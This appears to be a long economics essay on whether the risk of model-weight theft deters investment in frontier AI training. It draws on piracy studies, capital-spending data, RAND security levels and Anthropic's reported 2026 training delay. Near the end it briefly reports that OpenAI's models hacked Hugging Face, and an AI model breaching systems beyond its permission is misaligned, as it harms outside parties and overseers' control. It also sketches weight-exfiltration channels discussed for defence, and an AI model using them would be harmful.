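Insurance is more useful to a company that a single loss could ruin. By 2022 Anthropic had raised only hundreds of millions of dollars, so losing the earnings of one very expensive model could have put it out of business. A large company can absorb such a loss without a policy. Arrow pointed out that a corporation with many research projects, each small compared with its income, acts as its own insurance company. Shareholders can spread the risk further by owning small stakes in many companies.

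Arrow also explained why insurers are reluctant to cover this kind of loss completely. An insured owner has less reason to prevent a fire, and a developer with full cover would have less reason to pay for guards and restricted computers or to accept slower working methods. Insurers can make the customer bear part of each loss to preserve that incentive, but then the insurance removes only part of the risk. They also find it hard to tell bad luck from bad decisions. If a model's sales collapse three months after a theft, the cause may be the stolen copy, a better model from Google or the developer's own pricing.

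Ordinary cyber insurance usually pays for investigating a breach, restoring systems and handling legal claims, but it usually excludes the lost value of trade secrets. Some specialist policies do cover trade secrets, but a leading model would need a very large amount of coverage. At Anthropic's revenue in the second quarter of 2026, the 80% share from recent models would be about $9 billion for the quarter.

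Anthropic warned in its prospectus that it may be unable to insure itself adequately against harm caused by its models, CBS News reported. It thought a catastrophe might exceed the capacity of the whole insurance industry. Legal liability for harm is a different risk from lost sales, but the same theft could lead to both if the thief used the model for an attack. The person who replied to the insurance suggestion in 2022 was worried about this kind of harm, which no payment to the developer would repair.

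### Whether better security would raise investment

If theft discourages spending, better security should encourage it. Jordan argues in *Hot Take* that better security could make the world more dangerous. Only a philanthropist would pay to build AGI if anyone could steal any model. If models were impossible to steal, the first company or country to build AGI could dominate the others, and they would all have an enormous incentive to race. Jordan thinks each improvement in security between these extremes makes investment and racing more attractive.

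Suppose better security cuts the chance of theft from 20% to 10%, and a theft would still cost half the rents. In the model, the expected share of rents retained rises from 90% to 95%, and the best budget rises by roughly 11% at t = 0.5 or 31% at t = 0.8. On the trend of 2.4-fold growth a year, a run of a given size would happen about one and a half to four months sooner.

That estimate applies only if developers can turn a larger budget into a larger run. In 2026 Anthropic has plenty of money but too few chips, and it books most of its capacity at least a year ahead. Better security could lead it to order more chips for 2028, but wouldn't make next month's run much larger.

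Jordan was puzzled that investors gave OpenAI $40 billion when several governments could steal its models. The economic model suggests a possible explanation, which is that a high chance of theft doesn't have to mean a large commercial loss. A government that steals a model for espionage or military research might never sell it to OpenAI's customers, so the chance of theft, p, could be close to 1 while the loss, d, stayed close to zero. OpenAI could also earn a lot before a thief had enough chips to compete. This explanation works less well for the AGI that Jordan had in mind, since a government could use it to build rival industries, and the loss might then be nearly total.

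The main reply to Jordan is that security also gives developers time to be cautious. A developer with a six-month lead can spend two months testing a dangerous model and still release it four months ahead. If a rival already has the weights, it can release the model during those two months, and it may not test at all. Security work can also slow a developer down directly. Anthropic delayed pre-training of a new base model by more than a month while it strengthened its defences against weight theft, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Says Model-Theft Safeguards Delayed Frontier Training by More Than a Month* (2026).

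A developer with more time might still use it to get further ahead. In thezvi's reading of the prospectus, Anthropic won't slow development on its own and wants the whole industry to slow down together. Secure weights would make such an agreement easier to keep, though they wouldn't give companies a reason to make one. A company that paused would not have to worry that someone was using its best model to overtake it.

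Jordan acknowledges that his argument also leaves out misuse. He thinks the case for better security is much stronger for someone mainly worried about criminals or reckless groups using a stolen model. But he adds that if weights were obviously easy to steal, a company might recognise that someone would misuse a dangerous model and decide not to build it.

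## Whether copying has deterred large investments

The commenter who doubted the theft explanation in 2022 pointed to films and software, where companies spend hundreds of millions of dollars on files that anyone can copy. The spending model can't show whether the comparison is fair, because its result depends on numbers that nobody has measured for AI. Researchers have measured how copying affected sales in some other industries, and sometimes how it affected investment.

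Economists mostly agree that piracy costs sellers money. *Piracy and Copyright Enforcement Mechanisms*, a research review by Danaher, Smith and Telang, concluded that the vast majority of studies find significant harm to sales. An effect on what companies go on to make is much harder to find. In Digitopoly's *Piracy Undermining Content Creation* (2014), the economist Joel Waldfogel said that the damage from piracy did not show up in the evidence about new works.

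### Films

The most expensive films have cost more than $400 million. For a studio, a leak before release is the closest equivalent to stolen weights, because pirates can offer the film before the studio has sold any tickets. In *An Empirical Analysis of the Impact of Pre-Release Movie Piracy*, Ma, Montgomery and colleagues (2014) used a model of box-office revenue and data from a file-sharing site to estimate that films pirated before release earned 19% less than they would have if the piracy had started afterwards.

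If one film in ten leaks early, the expected loss is about 2% of revenue, which lowers the best budget by about 4% in the spending model at t = 0.5. The estimate leaves out piracy after release, which affects nearly every big film. It also covers films that studios had already paid for, so it doesn't measure whether they spent less on the next ones.

India is a better test. *Piracy and New Product Creation* (Telang and Waldfogel, 2014) covers 1985 to 2000, when video recorders and then cable television made it easy to watch new films without paying. By the late 1980s there were about 60,000 video parlours, almost all showing pirated copies. In the 1990s most neighbourhood cable operators broadcast two or three films a day, nearly always without a licence. The Mumbai High Court ruled in 1989 that operators needed the rights, but the authorities enforced this poorly, so for years copyright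 gave the film industry very little practical protection.

Telang and Waldfogel compared the revenue of films with similar audience ratings, using 1,842 popular Hindi films from 1960 to 2010. During the piracy years, revenue was 31% or 40% below the long-term trend, depending on the method (38% or 50% when measured as differences in logarithms). The number of new films had grown steadily since 1960 but fell sharply after 1985. Official records include dubbed versions and have gaps, so they counted films in four ways, and all four counts fell. Audience ratings also fell, which suggests that producers weren't making fewer but better films.

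Most of the estimates imply that a 1% fall in revenue per film led to 0.5% to 0.7% fewer films, though the lowest estimate is only 0.14%. If the 0.5% to 0.7% range also held for bigger losses, losing 10% of revenue would mean 5–7% fewer films, losing half would mean 29–38% fewer, and losing 90% would mean 68–80% fewer. Even a 90% loss would then reduce the number of films by less than the tenfold difference between a $1 billion training run and a $100 million one.

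The study has no direct measure of piracy. India's economy kept growing and film production rose in the United States, Britain and France, so a recession or a worldwide loss of interest in films is unlikely to have caused the fall in revenue. But television also brought legal programmes into people's homes, and competition from them may explain some of the fall. This uncertainty matters less for the relation between revenue and the number of films, since a producer who expects to earn less has the same reason to cancel a film whatever the cause.

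A bigger difficulty in applying the result to AI is that Indian films were cheap (under $400,000 on average even in 2010) and the study counts films, while the 2022 question was about the size of a single project. Hollywood is a closer comparison. Telang and Waldfogel report that the major studios' inflation-adjusted revenue grew from $9.2 billion in 1980 to $42.9 billion in 2007, while their output rose only from about 175 films a year to about 205. The studios could therefore afford to spend far more on each film. A loss of revenue might likewise make expensive projects smaller without making them much rarer.

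Some of that extra money went to stars, whose fees depend on what a film is likely to earn. Telang and Waldfogel therefore suggest that if piracy reduced Hollywood's revenue today, studios might negotiate lower fees and keep making films. AI developers also pay high prices for scarce inputs, mainly Nvidia's chips and experienced researchers. If copying made models less profitable, Nvidia and researchers would probably bear some of the loss through lower chip prices and salaries, so the computation used in a training run would fall by a smaller percentage than its cost.

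### Music

Recorded music lost even more revenue than Indian films did. Napster, the first widely used program for sharing music files, appeared in 1999, and American sales of recorded music roughly halved over the next twelve years. In *Copyright Protection, Technological Change, and the Quality of New Products*, Waldfogel (2012) tested whether new music got worse. One of his measures used critics' later lists of the best music. Two others used sales and airplay, adjusted for the music's age, on the reasoning that people keep buying and playing music from a good year for longer.

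None of the measures showed a decline after 1999, and the two based on sales and airplay suggested an improvement. The number of new recordings also rose. Digital technology had made music much cheaper to record, distribute and promote, which more than made up for the lost revenue. Without piracy, musicians might have made even more music with the cheaper technology.

The cost of training AI to a given level of ability is also falling, by about fourfold a year, which could hide a deterrent effect. But music is weak evidence about the largest projects, because cheap recording helped many people make inexpensive records, and Waldfogel measured the quality of the music but did not examine whether record companies still paid for expensive albums.

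### Games

Among products that can be copied as files, video games come closest to costing a billion dollars. Activision told an American court that it had spent more than $700 million developing the 2020 game *Call of Duty: Black Ops Cold War* over the product's life. A 2015 game in the same series had cost about $450 million. Activision spent this much despite decades of software piracy, which seems to support the commenter who thought theft wasn't a serious obstacle.

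However, much of what people pay for in *Call of Duty* is online play, which depends on Activision's servers. A pirate can copy the program but can't easily offer the matches, the other players or the accounts. Piracy may therefore have steered the biggest budgets towards games that are hard to copy. Developers of the leading AI models protect themselves similarly, by keeping the weights on their own servers and selling only the answers. Anyone who steals the weights gets around that protection, as would a pirate who also stole Activision's server software.

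Several game studios have had unfinished work stolen and kept working on their games. Valve had the source code of *Half-Life 2* stolen in 2003, and a playable early version spread online, but the finished game came out the next year and sold millions of copies. In 2022 a hacker posted about 90 clips of *Grand Theft Auto VI*. Its developer, Rockstar, said recovering cost $5 million, a small sum for a game of that size. In 2023 another group stole an early version of a *Wolverine* game from Insomniac, along with documents showing that the studio's *Spider-Man 2* had cost about $300 million.

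None of these studios appears to have abandoned a large project because of the theft. But players have little use for a half-built game, whereas stolen weights work as well as the original, so pirated copies of finished games are a better comparison. *The revenue effects of Denuvo digital rights management on PC video games* (Volckmann, 2024) covers 86 games that used Denuvo, a popular form of copy protection. When pirates broke the protection in the first week, the game lost about 20% of its revenue on average. If the protection lasted about twelve weeks, the loss was close to zero, because most customers had already bought the game.

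Timing matters in the same way for AI models, which also earn most of their money soon after release. If a developer was certain it would lose 20% of its rents, its best budget under the spending model would be 36% smaller at t = 0.5 and 67% smaller at t = 0.8. Games companies have increased their largest budgets despite the risk of piracy, but the games market has also grown, and nobody knows how large the budgets would have been without piracy.

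### Industrial research

Film and game pirates mostly copy for people who want to watch or play. A manufacturer that imitates a rival's product competes for the rival's customers, as a company with stolen model weights would. Mansfield's *Microeconomics of Technological Innovation* describes his 1981 study, with Mark Schwartz and Samuel Wagner, of 48 new products from American chemical, drug, electronics and machinery companies. On average, imitating a product cost about 65% as much as developing the original and took about 70% as long. Imitators had already copied 34 of the products, and the companies estimated the figures for the other 14.

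Imitation costs varied widely around these averages. For about half the products, they were either below 40% or above 90% of the original cost. For about one product in seven, imitation cost at least as much as the original, often because the first company had experience that its rivals lacked. This gives some support to the 2022 commenter's view that engineering know-how is hard to take. If distillation reduces training costs several-fold, it would fall at the cheaper end of this range, and weight theft would probably be cheaper still.

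Imitators could copy these products for about two-thirds of the original cost, and they copied 60% of the successful patented ones within four years. According to Mansfield, companies introduced the products anyway because they expected to make a profit before imitators did much damage. But the study covered only products that reached the market, so it left out any that companies had dropped for fear of being copied.

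Mansfield and his colleagues asked companies which of their patented products they would not have introduced without patents. The companies named about half, most of them drugs. Excluding drugs, the share was less than a quarter. In a later survey of 100 companies, those in pharmaceuticals and chemicals said patents were essential for at least 30% of their inventions, while those in office equipment, motor vehicles, rubber and textiles said they were essential for none. Companies benefit from patents and may exaggerate how much they need them, but that wouldn't explain why drug companies gave such different answers from carmakers.

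Drugs are unusual because a competitor can often learn most of what it needs by analysing a pill, then start making it quickly and cheaply. Developing a new drug can cost more than a billion dollars once failures are included. Model weights are similar, since they contain the results of all the research that went into them. Mansfield's results suggest that many developers would abandon their most expensive models if rivals could get the weights as easily as they can buy a pill and the law gave no protection. I think this is the strongest evidence for the theft explanation from any other industry, but it depends on rivals having easy access. An AI developer can keep its weights to itself, whereas a drug company has to sell its pills to the public.

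Most manufacturers rely on protections other than patents. *Protecting Their Intellectual Assets* (Cohen, Nelson and Walsh, 2000) reports a 1994 survey that asked 1,478 American industrial laboratories what share of their innovations each form of protection had worked for. On average, laboratories said that being first to market had worked for about 53% of their new products, secrecy for 51% and patents for 35%. Secrecy had become much more important since a similar survey in the early 1980s.

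AI developers also depend on secrecy and being first, so their position is less unusual than the commenter implies. But a thief who gets the weights ends both advantages. The survey also covered only companies already doing research, which must have found their protection good enough to keep doing it.

The law gives investors some protection in nearly all these cases, even where it doesn't stop all copying. A pirate can't openly sell a stolen film to a cinema chain, and a company can take an imitator to court. An AI developer could sue a domestic rival that used its stolen weights, but it could do little about a foreign intelligence service. None of these studies includes a hostile government as the copier. India when enforcement was weak comes closest to a market without legal protection, and film-making there shrank considerably but didn't collapse.

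### Spending after DeepSeek

On 20 January 2025 DeepSeek released the weights of R1, which performed about as well as OpenAI's o1. A week later Nvidia's shares fell 17% in one day, cutting almost $600 billion from its market value. Some investors feared that developers would need fewer chips. Others feared that an expensive model would earn little if a follower could match it within months, the same concern the 2022 commenter had about theft.

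The largest buyers of chips didn't cut their plans after Nvidia's shares fell. Microsoft had announced on 3 January that it would spend $80 billion on AI data centres in its financial year to June, and Meta had announced capital spending of $60–65 billion for 2025 on 24 January, three days before the fall. Neither later reduced its plan. In early February Alphabet announced $75 billion, when analysts had expected about $58 billion, and Amazon announced about $100 billion. Alphabet, Amazon and Meta all spent more in 2025 than they had announced.

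The table gives the four companies' capital spending in billions of dollars, from their financial reports. The figures for Microsoft and Meta include leases, and the totals were calculated before rounding.

| Company | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | 41 | 76 | 118 |
| Alphabet | 32 | 53 | 91 |
| Amazon | 53 | 83 | 132 |
| Meta | 28 | 39 | 72 |
| Total | 154 | 250 | 413 |
| Growth on the year before | – | 62% | 65% |

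Companies order chips and start new buildings a year or more ahead, so R1 could have changed only part of their 2025 spending. Their plans for 2026 are a better test. After reporting first-quarter results, the four companies planned to spend about $725 billion, 77% more than in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Spending therefore grew faster after R1 than before it.

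Dario Amodei had predicted something like this in *On DeepSeek and Export Controls* (2025), written within days of the fall in Nvidia's shares. He argued that when training gets cheaper, companies usually spend more on it, because a smarter model is so valuable that they put the savings into building a better one. This argument applies only if the better model will still earn enough after rivals have copied it.

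Capital spending is a rough measure of deterrence, because most of the equipment serves customers, and Amazon's total also includes warehouses and delivery equipment. Microsoft, Amazon and Google rent out computers, so they can profit from a copied model as well as from the original. Microsoft and Amazon both offered DeepSeek's R1 to their cloud customers within about ten days of its release. Cheap copies might therefore lead a cloud company to buy more chips, even while a developer that sells only its own models became more cautious.

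Competition also increased over the same period, so a company that feared copying might still have spent more to avoid falling behind. No one knows what the four companies would have spent without R1. If fear of copying had reduced their 2026 plans by 20%, they would otherwise have planned about $906 billion, or 121% more than in 2025. Growth that fast seems unlikely with chips and electricity in short supply, but a reduction of a few percent could easily go unnoticed.

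Spending by OpenAI and Anthropic is more direct evidence. OpenAI's forecast spending for 2026 and Anthropic's computing bills for that year are each several times what the company spent in 2024, even though Anthropic was accusing Chinese developers of distilling its models on a large scale. Either company would probably not increase spending this quickly if it expected copying to take most of a new model's value.

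These totals could still grow while individual runs stayed small, which would fit the commenter's theory if developers moved money from runs into research. The published estimates are consistent with that. Grok 4, trained after R1 came out, cost only about a quarter more than GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 probably used a smaller training run than either.

The timing suggests that the move to post-training was the main cause of the smaller runs, since it began with o1 in September 2024, four months before R1. OpenAI then appears to have returned to a larger base model with GPT-5.5 in 2026, after its rivals' copying had become much more visible. If fear of copying had been the main cause, OpenAI should have become more reluctant to build a larger model.

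Meta went further and gave its weights away. In July 2024 it released Llama 3.1 405B, which had taken 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP to train, nearly twice Epoch AI's estimate for GPT-4. Meta reported about 31 million H100 hours for the run, which would cost roughly $62 million at $2 an hour. Meta must have expected the run to be worth its cost even if anyone could download the model. However, Meta earns its money from advertising and can use a model to improve its own products even if competitors have it too. A company that depends on selling access to its models would lose more if competitors had them, and a billion-dollar run would put far more money at risk than Meta's did.

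## What secrecy and security cost a developer

A company that sells access to its models has to guard the weights, which takes money, staff and time. Companies that give their weights away, as Meta did with Llama, don't have to do this. The risk of theft can therefore delay a training run without lowering its budget. For example, a developer may still plan to spend a billion dollars but start later because its defences aren't ready.

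### Five levels of security

RAND, a research organisation, defined five security levels for model weights in a 2024 report. Ladish outlined them in a talk that February, a few months before the full version came out.

| Level | Attackers that a company at this level should be able to stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Individuals who attack at random |
| 2 | Criminals looking for easy targets, for example with ransomware or mass phishing emails |
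| 3 | Fairly well-resourced groups without a state behind them |
| 4 | Less capable states, and the most capable ones if the company is low on their list of targets |
| 5 | The most capable states when they badly want the weights |

Ladish guessed that most leading AI developers were then between levels 2 and 3. A company at that level might not keep out a group like Lapsus$, which Ladish described as not far from a bunch of teenagers. In 2022, Lapsus$ broke into the chip designer Nvidia by tricking people, and took source code and the usernames and passwords of 71,000 employees.

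He thought AI developers needed level 5 because they were likely to be among the top targets of the most capable states. The United States had spent more than $50 billion on the intellectual property of the F-35 fighter, but China still obtained many of the designs. Chinese hackers broke into some of the less secure contractors and used that access to reach others. An AI developer also relies on code and equipment from many other companies, any of which might let an attacker in.

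### What level 5 might cost

According to Ladish, RAND suggested that the research needed for level 5 could take as long as five years. He guessed that reaching level 5 would take about a third of an AI company's total budget, but warned that he had no well-calibrated estimate.

The Indian Express reported that Anthropic had revenue of $16.3 billion and an operating loss of $693 million in the first half of 2026, so its operating costs were about $17 billion. A third of that, $5.7 billion, is almost as much as Tom's Hardware's minimum estimate of what Anthropic spent on computing for training, research and its own work.

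The true share of spending that goes to security is probably much lower by now, because a company pays for much of its security, such as the design of a protected cluster, only once. A security programme costing $1 billion a year would take a third of a $3 billion budget, but only 3% of Anthropic's spending at its 2026 rate.

In the spending model from earlier, at t = 0.5, the best run costs $1 billion and makes a profit of $1 billion if theft is impossible. A 20% chance of a theft that takes half the rents lowers the best achievable profit to $810 million, so perfect security is worth at most $190 million to this developer. If security takes a third of the combined budget for the run and security, it costs $500 million, and the chance of theft would have to be about 59% for the developer to break even.

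This supports Ladish's view that companies have good commercial reasons to reach level 3, and in some cases level 4, but not level 5. A developer that pays for level 5 anyway puts itself at a disadvantage to those that don't. Much of the harm from a stolen model would also fall on people outside the company, so the company doesn't count that harm when deciding how much to spend on security. Ladish thought governments would probably have to help, although he considered the problem quite solvable because it needs no new science.

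A fixed security bill doesn't change the best size for a training run, because the developer pays the same amount whether the model is large or small. The last dollar spent on training is still worth as much as before. The bill matters if the company is short of money or if the added expense turns the whole project into a loss. In 2026 Anthropic had plenty of money, and security was more likely to slow it down.

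### How restrictions slow research

The simplest way to protect weights is to give fewer employees access to them. A company can also compartmentalise its research, so that each team knows only what it needs for its own work. Both measures slow people down, as Brundage points out in *Why I'm Not a Security Doomer*. Some employees can no longer contribute to the project, and fewer people look at each research problem. An engineer who solved a problem last year may never hear that another team is stuck on it.

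Tadepalli's formula for research progress gives a rough idea of what restrictions cost. If they make staff 10% less productive, progress slows by nearly 6%, and the developer would need about 14% more research compute to make up for it. For Anthropic, that would have cost roughly $800 million in the first half of 2026. The 10% is only an illustration, but it shows that tighter rules can cost far more than the guards and software that enforce them.

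Soon after the release of GPT-4.5, Brundage, an AI policy researcher, thought no leading company was more than a few months ahead of its closest competitor. He argued that a company in that position can't accept a security measure that slows its research by half or annoys its researchers so much that they leave for a rival. Most measures do much less damage, but introducing them all at once would be very disruptive, so companies tighten their rules gradually. Some traditional measures are impractical. For example, if American developers required security clearances for everyone, they would lose many non-citizens whose work they depend on.

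### Whether the weights can be protected

Brundage half-jokingly uses the term "security doomers" for people who think that developers can't stop the most capable states, or that trying would slow research too much to be worth it. He takes their case seriously. Israel and the United States sabotaged Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz with the Stuxnet attack, even though Iran had gone to great lengths to protect the plant. The attack reportedly cost around a billion dollars. A state willing to spend that much on sabotage might spend a similar amount to get a model that cost a billion dollars to train.

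He proposes protecting less, because he suspects that guarding most algorithmic secrets would cost too much when they are so easy to pass on. Weights are easier to guard because the file is large and hardly anyone needs to handle it directly. Even the company's own researchers can usually work by sending the model questions.

A thief could copy a 2-terabyte model in 27 minutes over an ordinary data-centre connection of 10 gigabits a second. If the developer limited outgoing traffic to 10 gigabytes a day, the same theft would take 200 days, and by then newer models would have overtaken the stolen one.

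A limit on volume works less well for a popular product. A billion answers a day, at 500 tokens each and about four bytes per token, also come to 2 terabytes, so a thief could hide the weights among the answers over a few weeks without adding much to the traffic. Brundage therefore wants equipment at both ends of each cable that lets through only approved kinds of data, and a careful review of anything unusual. He would also require several people to approve any transfer of weights and have guards watch anyone who goes near the chips.

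Confidential computing, which aims to keep data hidden even from people who control the machine processing it, did not yet work for production-size models when he wrote. He wanted governments and philanthropists to pay for research on it, and companies to share designs so that each one didn't have to solve the same problems alone.

Brundage and Ladish disagreed less than the titles of their pieces suggest. Both thought current defences would not stop a determined major power, and both wanted public support for better ones. Brundage was more hopeful mainly because he set a narrower goal. He pointed out that nobody had stolen a nuclear weapon and used it on New York, and that internet companies routinely protected cryptographic keys whose theft could cost billions. But a model is harder to protect than a key, which is a tiny file with one simple use, because a model runs on thousands of chips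 with constantly changing software. His plan is plausible for a finished model in a locked-down data centre, but harder to apply during training and research, when many engineers need to change the code that handles the weights.

### Anthropic delays its next model

Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement*, filed on 26 October 2026, disclosed that the company had recently decided to delay a large training run by more than a month for the sake of security, according to the passage quoted in Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*.

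The dates of the delay became public on 30 November, when Amodei (2026) published *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, an essay calling for laws to slow and supervise AI development. Anthropic had moved the start of pre-training for its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, according to WSOC-TV's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*. Tech Trenches treats the two disclosures as describing the same delay, which is very likely right. If so, Anthropic must have made the decision before the end of October.

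The prospectus mentions only theft as a reason for the delay, but the essay also mentions alignment, which is how reliably the model acts in line with human values and intentions. Daily Sabah's *Anthropic delays next AI model by at least 6 weeks* reported that Anthropic delayed the run "primarily in order to give us time" to protect the weights and improve alignment. Outsiders can't tell how long Anthropic would have delayed the run for security alone.

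Amodei wrote that no security incident had prompted the decision, nor any credible concern that one had occurred. He added that Anthropic would extend the delay if it wasn't satisfied with its progress by January. The news agency IANS reported that smaller research projects continued. Anthropic separately postponed the general release of some advanced models that had not met its standards, and limited its own use of another while it ran more tests.

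Mathur gives the fullest account of what Anthropic was doing with the time. It had built highly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models, and had found and fixed more than 18,000 security flaws in its internal systems, a number Amodei called typical of AI-driven searches across the industry. The number is hard to interpret because a flaw may be trivial or give an attacker a way to the weights. The company was also replacing other companies' software with its own, which Claude helped to write. That should reduce the supplier risk that worried Ladish, although new code also has flaws.

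Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to security, alignment, monitoring and safeguards, mostly from its pre-training, reinforcement learning and inference teams. It was now moving more than 100 others, including some of its senior technical leaders. Even at a junior researcher's pay, 100 people would cost about $35 million a year. That is a small sum for Anthropic, but it also loses the work some of these people would otherwise have done on its next model.

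### What six weeks are worth

Amodei called the training delay "very substantial" in such a close race (Lotz 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*).

Suppose the new model would have led the market for six months, until a rival overtook it on a date that Anthropic couldn't influence. If the rents arrive evenly over that time, a six-week delay would lose 23% of them, which equals the expected loss from a 46% chance of a theft that takes half. For a single model, the delay would therefore make commercial sense only if it lowered the chance of such a theft by at least 46 percentage points.

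The new defences should also protect later models. If they protect four models that earn equal amounts, the delay breaks even once it lowers the chance of theft by about 12 percentage points for each. Waiting also has a small benefit, because training methods improve in the meantime. Epoch AI estimates that they improve threefold a year. At that rate, a run that starts six weeks later gets about 13% more out of the same computation, provided the researchers keep finding better methods during the delay.

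Idle chips could have made the delay much more expensive. Six weeks of computing at the largest site planned for Anthropic would be worth about $780 million at $2 per chip-hour. But Anthropic had more customer demand than it could serve, so it could have used the chips set aside for the run to answer customers' requests. A company with spare chips and few customers would find the same delay harder to afford.

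Anthropic may also have accepted a commercial loss. As a public benefit corporation, it has to balance its shareholders' financial interests against its public purpose of developing AI responsibly. It warned investors that delays in training could hold back revenue and leave it behind competitors, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026).

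Tech Trenches is sceptical of the announcement. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and Anthropic alone will decide when its security is good enough. The products that bring in money came out as usual, with Claude Opus 5.5 in September and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 in November. Still, Tech Trenches believes that Anthropic did postpone something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. The delay is probably real, but its length depends on a November start date that outsiders have to take on trust.

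Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day of the essay, WSOC-TV reported, but that may not mean investors were unworried about the delay. Tech Trenches notes that the index company MSCI was adding the shares to its global indexes at that day's close, so some funds had to buy them whatever they thought of the essay.

In August 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that Astra, which it had not yet released, would reach the critical level of cyber risk in its own safety framework. It therefore paused internal work on Astra that did not meet its new security requirements, Reuters reported. A rule like this lets teams that already meet the requirements carry on and gives the others a strong reason to catch up quickly. OpenAI also paused some training after its models hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Hindustan Times. That pause was a response to the hack and is not evidence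 that OpenAI feared theft.

### What secrecy saves

Developers also protect their lead by not publishing how they trained a model. This needs no guards or special clusters, but the benefit may be fairly small.

Training a model like GPT-3 requires choosing settings such as how strongly each training step changes the weights and how much text the model processes per step. Finding good values takes many trial runs. Cottier, who later led the study of training costs, estimated that publishing these values would save a competitor replicating the model 8% of the total computing cost, with a 90% interval of 1% to 20%. For GPT-3, 8% was about $440,000.

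In the catch-up formula, a rival that saves 8% catches up about three weeks sooner, with a range of about three days to two months across Cottier's interval. Withholding the settings might therefore extend a developer's lead by about half as much as Anthropic gave up by delaying its run. This comparison is rough because the estimate is for models of GPT-3's generation and covers only the settings. Withholding a method that nobody else has thought of could extend the lead far more.

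Secrecy also hinders small competitors more than large ones. Cottier estimated that if OpenAI had published GPT-3's training code, EleutherAI would have finished its model GPT-NeoX-20B about two months earlier. Meta would have saved only about two weeks on OPT-175B, because it had more engineers and more experience. Keeping its code secret therefore gives a developer less protection from the rivals most able to take its customers.

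### What secrecy costs

When developers stop publishing, they repeat each other's experiments. If five companies each spend $10 million testing the same idea and it doesn't work, $40 million of the $50 million produces nothing new. Companies have rarely had much reason to publish failures, but when they publish a successful method, others at least learn which direction to take. A company that compartmentalises its research can have the same problem, with its own teams repeating each other's work.

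A developer can avoid some of this by reading what others publish while publishing nothing itself, but only as long as the others keep publishing. In 2022, Cottier was 70% confident that the three leading developers would be more secretive in every later year than they were that year. OpenAI's GPT-4 report was early evidence for this prediction.

Secrecy can also make hiring harder. Researchers build their reputations on published work that others can check and reproduce. Cottier suspected this was one reason companies had kept publishing so many details despite the commercial risk. A researcher who can't publish will probably want something in return, such as higher pay or access to more chips.

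Amodei writes that many of Anthropic's recruits joined because it was known for some responsible practice, and that competitors became more interested in the practice once candidates told them about it. If that's right, a reputation for good security might help with recruitment even though the security itself slows daily work. But Zvi suggests in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that candidates may mention such practices because it helps them get the job, since they know Anthropic wants people who fit its culture.

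Secrecy also makes outside evaluation harder. Anthropic and OpenAI have both promised to let independent evaluators work inside the company with the same access as employees. Zvi argues that they have fallen short because they have intellectual property to hide, which makes full access expensive and annoying to provide. Even a company with nothing embarrassing to conceal would face this problem, since an evaluator with that much access could pass on a valuable method.

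Limited access can still be useful. In 2026 Anthropic let researchers from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, review internal data and interview its staff. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier, WSOC-TV reported. At that pace, a six-week halt would lose as much progress as a three-month halt would have the year before. Without METR's review, outsiders would have had only the company's own account of its progress.
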